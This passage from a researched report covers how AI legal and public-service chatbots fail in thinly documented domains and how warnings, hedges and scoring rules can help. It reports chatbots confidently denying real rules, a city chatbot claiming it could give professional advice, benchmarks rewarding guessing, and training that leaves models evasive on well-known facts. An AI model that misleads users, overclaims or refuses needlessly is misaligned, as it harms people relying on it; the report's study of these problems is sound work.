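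Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states it searched at once. On 24 questions about workers whom a state excludes from unemployment insurance, it changed 12 answers when it searched three states instead of all states. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 66% to 83%.

The corrections in the last row fix omissions in the answer key, which was the Department of Labor's comparison. In 181 cases, STARA reported a rule that the comparison did not list. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. The government lawyers had missed these rules, many of which concerned when a state lets people keep benefits it paid them by mistake. At least 8% of the answer key was therefore wrong.

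Afane and colleagues corrected only STARA's score, so its 92% is not directly comparable with the commercial results. They did check a sample of the rules that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI had reported but that were missing from the answer key, and found that 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI were real. If the same shares held for all such cases, the corrections would add about 2 points to Lexis+ AI's accuracy and 4 to Westlaw AI's, before subtracting anything for newly discovered rules that the two tools had missed. STARA would still be well ahead. Its corrected score may be slightly too high, because nobody looked again for rules that both STARA and the lawyers had missed.

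The confidence corrections discussed in the previous section depend on graded answers, so the faulty key affects them too. The comparison missed nine rules in Michigan, which affected 29% of the questions about that state, and none in Arizona or Kentucky. A developer who used it to set confidence scores would have marked many correct answers about Michigan as errors and warned users away from them.

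Some of STARA's remaining errors came from old rules that are still printed in current legal codes. Michigan's code contains a method for calculating benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and STARA returned it as the state's method. Showing the code's date would not have revealed this error, because the code was current and only the rule had expired.

STARA takes about 20 minutes to answer a batch of five questions for one state, so its accuracy shows what careful retrieval can achieve rather than what a chatbot user gets in a few seconds.

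### When the search finds nothing

If none of the fetched documents contains the answer, a careful system should tell the user. In one version of the LaborBench test, the model had to name the section that supported its answer or reply that none was relevant. It found no relevant section almost a fifth of the time. In those cases, it identified only 12% of the rules that existed and answered that the rest did not exist.

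The instructions help explain this result. They suggested that the model answer "false" if no section seemed relevant, and the test accepted only "true" or "false". The system therefore turned "I found no such rule" into "there is no such rule", which would give a user no reason to look elsewhere.

STARA made a similar mistake for a different reason. Utah, Oregon and Nevada have rules that let some unemployed people look only for part-time work, but these are in regulations or policy documents. STARA searched only statutes, so it answered that the states had no such rule.

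These results don't show whether irrelevant documents make a model less willing to decline. To measure that, a tester would have to compare how often the same model declines with no documents, with the right document and with documents that lack the answer. Neither LaborBench study did this, and the yes-or-no format made it impossible.

One exchange in the study by Magesh and colleagues shows why the effect is plausible. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool retrieved a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, apparently because of the name, and presented it as one of his. The irrelevant document gave the model a real case name, court and date to put in a false answer. But retrieval does not always have this effect, since Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer the great majority of questions built on a false premise.

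A developer can run a simple test before release to see whether the system notices that a source is missing. They take questions the system answers correctly, remove the sections containing the answers from its sources, and ask again. Any firm answer it still gives is a lucky guess, something the model remembered, or a sign that it failed to notice the source was missing.

### Two public chatbots

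New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. The city promised information from more than 2,000 official web pages, so the chatbot seemed to have enough documents to draw on. Five months later, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024) described answers that would have led users to break the law. According to the chatbot, restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Similar errors appeared in other languages.

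Several of the wrong answers denied that a rule existed. According to the chatbot, no city rule required businesses to accept cash, none covered telling staff about schedule changes, and nothing limited residential rents. The model could have given these answers because the search found no relevant page and it took this to mean that there was no rule. But the reporters could not see inside the system, and the model may instead have misread or ignored a page it had fetched.

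Asking again would not have exposed the error about vouchers. One reporter once got the right answer, but ten staff members asked the same question and all got the wrong one.

The chatbot's page carried a small note warning that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content", but also described it as trained to provide official information. The page suggested checking answers against the links provided. A city spokesperson defended this advice to Engadget, in *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), but The Markup found that answers often came without links.

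The city kept the chatbot online and made the warning more prominent. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the page now called it a beta product and told visitors not to use its replies as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The developers had put the warning on the page but apparently not in the instructions or documents that the model used.

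The property site Brick Underground reports that the page also warned of the chatbot's limited knowledge outside New York business topics. The errors about cash and tips were within those topics, so this warning did not cover them.

The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. By January 2026, visitors had to accept its limitations before using it. That month Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down.

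The Alaska court system's probate assistant, which also answers from fetched documents, referred testers to a law school in Alaska, although the state has none. This differs from the error by New York's chatbot, which denied rules that existed. The Alaska model may have filled a gap in its documents with something that is true of most other states.

### Warning that a town's code is missing

A system can keep an exact record of which laws it holds, even though it may not detect that it has misread one. For example, Peskoff and colleagues publish a list of the codes they obtained alongside the texts in LOCUS, the collection of American local codes described earlier. They don't propose using this list for warnings, but a developer could.

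The system would identify the town in the question and check whether it was on the list before the model wrote anything. If it wasn't, the user would see "This town's code is not in my sources." This warning needs only one list entry for each city or county, while correcting a confidence score requires graded answers.

The list has to name the town itself, not just the county. The public version of LOCUS has one code for each of 2,309 of the country's 3,144 counties. Peskoff and colleagues chose either the county's own code or its largest city's, whichever was longer. These counties account for 94% of the US population, but many of their residents live under a code that is not included. If a county's entry is its largest city's code, a county-level check would show no gap for someone in the second-largest city, and the system might answer with the larger city's noise rules without a warning.

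The kind of code matters too. County codes contain more about zoning, and city codes more about nuisances and public order. A system that holds only the county's code might therefore be well equipped for a question about building on farmland but not for one about a neighbour's dog. The division is different in the north-east, because towns there control more of the land use.

Other records would make other specific warnings possible:

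| Problem | What the developer has to record | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected the town's code | Whose codes the system holds | "This town's code is not in my sources." |
| The rule is in a regulation | Which kinds of law it holds for each place | "I searched the statutes but not the regulations." |
| The search fetched another place's rule | The place each document applies to | "This is the county's rule. Your city may have its own." |
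| The law has changed | When the developer copied each document | "My copy of this law is from 2023." |
| The model misread the right text | No record can show this | None for the particular answer |

Hariri and Ho's collection of state law dates from 2023, so a public chatbot that used it today would need the fourth warning on every answer. The last problem is the hardest because the system has the right document and no record shows anything missing. If users learn to expect a warning whenever a source is missing, they may trust answers without one too much, including those that cite the right section but misread it.

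An answer can still be useful when the system can't find the town code. State law may settle the question, or the town may have no rule on the subject. The system can explain state law and add that it could not check for a stricter local rule.

Even a complete collection of sources will contain no local ruling on an undecided point of Guernsey contract law. The system should report that it found no Guernsey decision, not that no rule applies, because a Guernsey court might well follow the English rule.

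## How should a warning be worded and shown?

A developer who knows that a system lacks a town's legal code must still decide how to warn users. The options include a fixed line under the chat box, a banner for certain places or languages, hedged wording in the answer, a highlighted phrase, a list of sources and a referral to an office. Researchers have tested most of these on users, but with medical questions, trivia and similar tasks rather than local law.

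### One tenant, six warnings

Suppose a tenant in a small American town moved out five weeks ago, is still waiting for the deposit and asks a chatbot what the law requires. The chatbot correctly replies that state law gave the landlord 30 days to return it. But the town also requires landlords to pay interest on deposits. The chatbot doesn't have the town's code, so its answer leaves out the interest the tenant could claim.

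Here are six ways to warn this tenant. The last column is for a variant of the example in which the system has every relevant law but the model has misread the deadline.

| Form | What the tenant might see | Reveals the missing code? | Reveals a misread deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | No | No |
| Banner for the place | "This assistant is less reliable on the law of small towns." | In part | No |
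| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think the landlord had 30 days." | No | Only if a detector catches it |
| Mark on a claim | The words "30 days" in a warning colour | No | Only if a detector catches it |
| Sources and dates | "State tenancy act, copied March 2026. Your town's code is not in my sources." | Yes | No, but the tenant can read the act |
| Referral | "The town clerk can tell you about local deposit rules." | In part | No |

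Only the display of sources shows that the code is missing. It can do this because the developer keeps a record of which codes the system holds. A hedge or a highlight has to attach to something in the answer, and the answer omits the interest rule. Here both would mislead by casting doubt on the deadline, which is correct. Omissions like this also explained most of the gap between English and Spanish answers in the American election study.

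The forms also differ on the four tests for a good warning:

| Form | True? | Specific? | Only when needed? | Gives a next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Yes | No | No | Vaguely |
| Banner | If the developer has measured it | To a subject, place or language | Shown on good and bad answers alike | If the developer adds one |
| Hedge | If it matches the model's accuracy | Rarely | If the detector works | No |
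| Mark on a claim | If the detector works | Yes | If the detector works | Shows what to check |
| Sources and dates | If the records are right | Yes | The note about a gap is | Yes, read the source |
| Referral | If the office exists and can help | Depends on the wording | If tied to a known gap | Yes |

A developer can combine forms of warning. A good note for this tenant would be "State law gave your landlord 30 days. I don't have your town's code, which may add rules on deposits. The town clerk can show it to you."

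### Notices that never change

A standing disclaimer is the easiest warning to add, but it has the weakest support. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false information from AI systems and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a notice that it can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice. In another, a warning focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. A tenant may need to know which part of an answer to doubt, and general distrust doesn't help with that.

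Another experiment did find some effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), researchers measured how far people moved towards an AI system's advice when estimating a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees the advice "200" and settles on 150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the advice completely. Fewer people had weights close to 1 when they saw a standing disclaimer than when they saw no warning, and highlighting uncertain parts of the answer had a similar effect. But moving less toward the advice is an improvement only when the advice is bad. The researchers also used logic questions from a law school entrance exam, and they warn that results from one task may not hold for another.

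When a notice fails, it is often unclear why. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The missing steps matter because the right design depends on which step failed. A more visible disclaimer may help a tenant who overlooked it, but not one who followed it by looking up the state act, found "30 days" and stopped there, missing the town's rule.

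### Telling people where a system is weak

More targeted information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study with three kinds of task in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. This is the closest evidence in favour of a banner about small-town law, but it is indirect, because none of the studies in the review compared subject areas. They therefore can't show whether people check more carefully when they know that a subject is error-prone.

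A developer that has estimated error rates by domain could make its banner more informative by including them. For example, "In our tests, this assistant got about three in four statistics on African countries wrong" would fairly describe Claude Opus 5 answering without search, and users would know how much checking to expect.

Banners about language can also be false. The Welsh Language Commissioner reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) that some chatbots on platforms such as WhatsApp reply in Welsh and then state that they don't support it. According to the Commissioner, many language models already process Welsh to a high standard, but providers do not always enable it. A Welsh speaker who sees the message could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model's Welsh is poor.

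The Commissioner therefore wants organisations to test a system in Welsh before they put it into service. They could use the results to decide what a banner should contain. They have to test the product people will see, because a score for the underlying model would not have revealed the WhatsApp problem.

### "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear"

The evidence for hedges is stronger. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which the team based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

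One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

People who saw no hedges agreed with the assistant 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by smaller amounts that could have been chance. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given that half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

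An exploratory analysis shows how often people gave the right answer, depending on whether the assistant was right and whether that particular answer carried a hedge:

| Group | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
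| General group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful even with answers that had no hedge. People who saw them avoided 43.6% of the errors in those answers, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge (last column). General hedges seem to have affected only how people treated the answers that carried them. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while general ones did not.

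Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges are more effective, and overall accuracy was higher with them. But caution that spreads to every answer is a drawback when a system is weak on one town's law and strong on the rest.

People also inferred different reasons for the doubt from the two wordings. Of those who saw general hedges, 51.5% attributed them to conflicting sources or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person ones. People were more likely to blame the assistant's own limits when the hedge was in the first person (20.7% against 7.4%). A few thought the hedge was meant to avoid liability, and a user who believes that has little reason to check anything.

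This suggests that the wording should match the reason documentation is thin. If the courts of Guernsey have not decided a point, "the law on this isn't settled" is accurate, while "I'm not sure" wrongly implies that someone else would know. If the model lacks a town's code, the uncertainty comes from a gap in the system's information. But only a fifth of people understood a first-person hedge that way, so it is safer to state the cause outright.

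### When a hedge does more harm than good

A hedge helps when the answer is wrong and can hurt when it is right. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the balance:

change in users' accuracy = w × gain − (1 − w) × loss

First-person hedges produced a gain of 8.4 points on wrong answers (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and a loss of 3.0 points on right ones, so they help if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. General hedges produced a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, so they help if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong.

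Claude Opus 5 got 74% of its answers about African statistics wrong, and 4% of its answers about African culture. By this estimate, a first-person hedge on every answer about statistics would raise users' accuracy by about 5 points, while hedging every answer about culture would lower it by about 2.5 points. A developer who made the model hedge every answer about Africa would therefore lose some of that gain.

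The break-even points are probably too low for a question like the tenant's. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question then has the right one, but a tenant who stops believing "30 days" still has to find the real deadline. People might also react differently to a system that is usually right. And the formula treats all errors alike, although missing a court date is worse than losing a week's interest.

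The exact phrase matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer that began in a certain way:

| Opening words | Chose to rely |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

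All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The overall range is much too wide to be chance. A model that writes "I'm not sure, maybe" about an answer with a 60% chance of being right will discourage almost everyone from relying on that answer.

### The same hedge in another language

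Even a word-for-word translation of a hedge can change its effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

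The team also asked GPT-4o exam questions in each language, told it to express its confidence, and counted how often it was wrong when it sounded certain. Multiplying this error rate by the share of people who relied on confident phrases gives an estimate of how often a confident answer would mislead someone:

| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | People who relied on confident phrases | Product |
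|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The product is a rough guide, because the two percentages come from different questions and multiplying them is accurate only if people rely equally on right and wrong answers. It also covers only answers that sounded certain, while 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think".

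That may not have protected Japanese readers as it should have. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on an answer in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. They also cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones. Leaving out a hedge can therefore increase reliance.

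For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross asked readers of seven languages how confident an AI system seemed in its answers. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers at four levels of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Readers gave a lower and an upper percentage for each of 80 answers in their language.

Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values than the others at the lowest level of certainty, and Japanese readers gave lower ones at the highest. But at the second-lowest level, English and German readers gave higher values than Italian and Hindi readers, so the pattern was too inconsistent for a simple correction. A single reader's range was also wide, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. A hedge is therefore too imprecise to show whether a model is right 42% or 55% of the time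 on a small state's law.

The samples are small. The team recruited ten readers per language and kept all ten in English, French, German and Italian, nine in Japanese, eight in Chinese and seven in Hindi. They dropped readers who gave a low-certainty phrase a value above 60% or a high-certainty one a value below 40%. Some of these readers may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrase that way, in which case the real differences are larger. On the other hand, native speakers did not check all the phrases in advance, so the Italian ones may have been stronger.

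The Japanese results of the two studies may be compatible, although they look contradictory. Readers can recognise that a phrase sounds doubtful, give it a low confidence rating, and still use the answer because they take the doubt as ordinary politeness.

Both teams acknowledge that all their languages are well resourced, and Kim and colleagues tested only English. None of these experiments shows how speakers of Yorùbá, Welsh or Greenlandic interpret a hedge from a chatbot, and none followed people with a real local legal problem. Until someone runs such a study, a developer would do better to name the gap ("I don't have this town's code") than to rely on a phrase whose strength is unknown. It would also help to have a native speaker write the warning, since a model with weak Yorùbá may garble it.

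### Links, dates and marked claims

Sources do more than explanations to help people avoid errors. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it. A paragraph on why states regulate deposits might make the tenant more confident in the answer but no more likely to discover the town's rule.

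But many people never open the sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link for roughly a third of the answers but reported using the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant accepted an answer if the title of a link seemed to agree with it. The part of a source that people see without clicking should therefore include the information that matters. A label such as "State tenancy act, copied March 2026" shows the level of government and the date of the copy, which a footnote number does not.

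People who find a problem with a source don't always change their answer. In a small interview study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people became less confident when links were broken, when sources looked disreputable or when ChatGPT changed its answer. But they changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 cases. The researchers did not design the study to produce statistics, so the figure is only an illustration.

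Explicitly stating that no data exist has also been shown to change behaviour, according to Blanchard and colleagues. They doubt that organisations' chatbots would make such statements on their own, but a developer who keeps a record of the system's sources can have ordinary software add them.

Highlighting doubtful words can also change readers' behaviour, but it requires a detector that can assess single claims. The detectors described earlier were far from perfect even on whole answers, and some were much less accurate in a new language. Like a warning about missing sources, highlighting can also make unmarked text look checked, even when it contains an error such as a false section number.

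Highlighting can help with missing sources if the system writes out claims it would otherwise leave implicit. For example, the system might write "I found no town rule on deposits." If its search record has no search of the town's code, the software can mark that sentence as unverified.

### Sending the user to a person

A referral to an adviser may be the most useful warning for someone facing an eviction or a court date, because the adviser can ask questions the person doesn't know to raise, such as whether a tenant's building is inside the town's limits. None of the 18 studies in the review tested a referral.

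The reviewers describe one result that shows why good information may not be enough. When members of the public used leading models to work out what condition a patient had and what care to seek, they did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources. The same could happen in law, where a tenant has to give the chatbot the relevant facts and then act on its reply.

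A referral should name a real office that can answer the user's question. The Alaska court system's assistant sent testers to a law school that doesn't exist, so developers should draw names and phone numbers from a maintained list rather than let the model make them up. A town clerk can usually supply the town code but may refuse to interpret it, in which case a tenants' advice service or legal aid office is the better choice for a question like "Can I claim this?"

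Adding "Consult a lawyer" to every reply creates a standing disclaimer, which has a drawback. A better referral includes the specific point to raise, such as "Ask whether the town requires interest on deposits."

### What developers publish and what the law requires

Developers already publish some warnings, but few ordinary users will see them. Anthropic's table of scores by language, for example, is on a page for developers rather than in the chat window.

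Publishing the table still helps, because a business that builds a chatbot on the model can use it to decide what to show. For example, the business could respond to a smaller model's lower Yorùbá score by showing a notice or switching to a stronger model. The table would be more useful for this if it also gave error rates on local questions.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar disclosure, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Speakers of a minority language could count as such a group, though the article doesn't mention languages. High-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret the law, and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A general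 chatbot that answers a tenant's question would normally not count as high-risk. Even when Article 13 applies, the information goes to the organisation, which might not pass it on.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and benefits, so providers need to check the amended timetable.

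Article 50 applies to ordinary chatbots and requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. That notice would not alert the tenant to a missing town code.

A notice may not protect the organisation either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The case gives organisations a reason to fix known gaps as well as disclose them.

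### Is an imperfect service better than none?

Advising speakers of a minority language to switch to English can get them more accurate answers but still be unacceptable to them. In Wales, more than 130 organisations must follow standards that require them to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. The Welsh Language Commissioner considers that an English-only chatbot would breach these standards, as would official machine translations that no person has reviewed. An organisation with a weak Welsh chatbot therefore has to improve the Welsh service or have people provide it, rather than just add a banner that sends users to the English one.

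Some language commissioners object to the use of AI itself. On 11 September 2026 the Irish-language news site Tuairisc.ie reported criticism from Canadian commissioners in *Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga le seirbhísí*. Carl Bouchard, Ontario's commissioner for French-language services, argued that speakers of a majority and a minority language should get the same kind of service. By that reasoning, an organisation that serves the majority through people should not serve the minority through AI.

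Bouchard's argument is about equality, so neither better accuracy nor a better warning would answer it. By that argument, an AI service in French would be acceptable if English speakers got one too.

The opposing case is strongest where people would otherwise have no help in their language. The Committee of Experts of the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, a Council of Europe body, stated in 2022 that AI can make these languages easier to use in everyday life. The Welsh Commissioner lists live translation, captions and speech tools among the possible benefits. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026) found that Irish still has only a limited place in public services that use AI. An Irish speaker who wants help outside office hours may have to choose between an imperfect chatbot in Irish and one in English.

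The two positions conflict most directly when an organisation has staff for the majority language and nobody for the minority one. A chatbot would give minority speakers help they lack today, but it could also make it easier for the organisation never to hire anyone who speaks their language. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the organisation treats the chatbot as a stopgap, and a user can't tell that from a disclaimer.

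A warning can avoid making the inequality worse. It should appear in the user's language and offer contact with a person who speaks it, if there is one. If the only available staff speak English, the warning should make that clear before the user calls.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Cornish-language organisation Kowethas commits to using no generative AI and to warning the public about the poor quality of AI-generated Cornish. It also plans to help maintain a directory of trustworthy material made by people. For learners, who may be unable to recognise bad Cornish, the directory could be more useful than the warning because it shows them what to use instead.

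## Can training make a model hedge or decline only where it is weak?

Developers can train a model to decline questions in thinly documented domains when its uncertainty is high, or to hedge its answers in proportion to that uncertainty. Either kind of training has to be selective, because a model that declined or hedged on every legal question would help a tenant no more than a standing disclaimer.

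### The case for declining and the case for hedging

Declining protects people from wrong answers more reliably than hedging, because nobody can act on an answer that a model doesn't give. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge still got the question wrong about half the time. Declining is also safer when another program acts on the model's output, since a program may ignore a phrase such as "I think".

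Yona and colleagues argue for hedging. A model might be 60% confident in each of 100 answers and get 60 of them right. If it can only answer or decline, it has to treat all 100 alike, so it either states 40 falsehoods or withholds 60 correct answers. Hedging lets it give all 100 and mark them as uncertain. Yona and colleagues therefore define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count. This definition doesn't by itself protect a user who ignores the hedge.

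Measuring faithful uncertainty means comparing two numbers for each claim. The first is the model's internal confidence, which is the share of its answers that do not contradict the claim when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The second is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates this second number.

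faithfulness = 1 − average difference between the two numbers

Suppose a model is asked about a landlord's deadline and answers "30 days" in three replies out of five, with other deadlines in the rest. Its internal confidence in "30 days" is 60%. If readers take "The deadline is 30 days" as 95% certain, that wording has a faithfulness of 0.65, while "I think it's 30 days" scores 1 if they take it as 60% certain. Current models typically score 0.5–0.7 on an adjusted version of this measure, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

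Yona and colleagues consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors. A model can report how consistent its answers are without establishing what the law is.

### Who loses the right answers?

The drawback of declining arises because confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In their simulation, Yona and colleagues generated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped with those of wrong answers enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so poor calibration could not explain the result.

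To cut wrong answers from 25 to 5 in every 100 questions, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers. It then declined 59 questions and gave 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The 5% target is a share of all questions, so about 12% of the answers it gave were wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say no current method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge.

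The simulation does not distinguish between subjects, but the loss could fall very unevenly. Suppose a model answers 900 questions about well documented places, 80% of them correctly, and 100 about small places, 30% of them correctly. That again makes 75% overall. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap in both groups as they do in the simulation, and that the developer allows 50 wrong answers in total:

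| Rule for answering | Well documented places | Small places |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 720 right, 180 wrong | 30 right, 70 wrong |
| One cut-off, with scores that ignore the place | 346 right, 36 wrong | 14 right, 14 wrong |
| One cut-off, with confidence corrected for each place | 410 right, 50 wrong | None |

If the scores don't depend on location, people in small places lose the same share of right answers as people elsewhere. But half of the answers that people in small places still receive are wrong, compared with about one in ten elsewhere.

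With corrected confidence, the model answers only when it is at least 84% sure, which it almost never is about small places. People there lose all 30 right answers, compared with 43% for everyone else, but they also avoid 70 wrong ones. Getting no answer may be better if the question is about an eviction date. For something a user can check in a minute, such as which form to file, an answer with a 30% chance of being right could still be a useful lead.

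The exact numbers depend on the assumed overlap, and a better detector would allow some answers about small places. But a strict cut-off will usually block a model's answers on the subjects where it has the least information, even when it has some. A developer can limit this by having the model give a hedged answer below the cut-off or search for a source. Yona and colleagues argue that awareness of uncertainty matters even more for models with search tools, because it should determine when to search and how much weight to give the results.

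Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline rare questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning and coding. They recommend measuring these side effects when evaluating such training.

### When the model is sure and wrong

A hedge that reflects internal confidence can't help when the model is confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct.

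These mistakes may be common in thinly documented domains. In the Medicaid test, more than 40% of the income limits that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave twice in a row were wrong. A perfectly faithful model, as defined above, would state those figures without a hedge, although two attempts are too few to measure confidence well. It would also not hedge if it consistently gave the rule from a better documented place.

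Some researchers expect better probes to find a signal of truth inside the model, which would make such errors detectable. Yona and colleagues support the search but doubt that a universal signal exists for every rare fact. The Polish and Urdu results above give that doubt some support, because probes often recognised a name without separating right answers from wrong ones, or failed when applied to another language.

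A model may also learn to hedge without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name. They consider this a failure because the hedge no longer reflects the particular answer. For a user, it would serve as a warning about the whole domain. On Polish names, that warning would be appropriate for Qwen3-14B but not for Bielik-11B.

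Even an accurate measure of a model's doubt does not show why the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues want models to distinguish an unclear question from a fact they don't know, because the first calls for "It depends on what you meant" and the second for "I don't recall". A model with only a single confidence score could not tell a tenant asking about local law whether to name the town or look up the town's code.

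### Making a wrong guess cost something

Training can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, who showed that common tests give a model nothing for admitting ignorance, propose setting a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

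p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.6 | Answer |
| 80% | +0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 0 | Either |
| 60% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 20% | −2.2 | Decline |

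On 100 questions like those about Nigerian statistics, a model that always answered and was right 20 times would score 20 − 240 = −220 points. A model that declined every question would score 0, so the penalty reverses their ranking under ordinary scoring, where the first model would lead 20 to 0.

Indian university entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the confidence threshold, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers should add the penalty to the tests they already use to compare models. A separate hallucination test would have little effect if the main tests continued to reward guessing.

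The right confidence threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At a threshold of 0.75, a model with 42% confidence in its answer about a small state's law should decline. At 0.4, a wrong answer loses only two thirds of a point, so answering scores slightly better on average than declining. The lower threshold might suit someone looking for leads, but not someone with a court date. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to set a threshold for every use, and would accept a somewhat arbitrary one as long as the model's instructions state it.

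### From a test score to a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this scoring rule to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. They stated a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and rewarded or penalised the answer accordingly.

This did not work in their preliminary experiments. The model declined about equally often at every threshold. It declined too often even when a wrong answer carried no penalty, and it was still overconfident at the strictest setting. So even with training, stating a rule in the prompt was not enough to make the model follow it.

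They had more success when the model had to write a confidence score, c, beside each answer. The reward was 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right:

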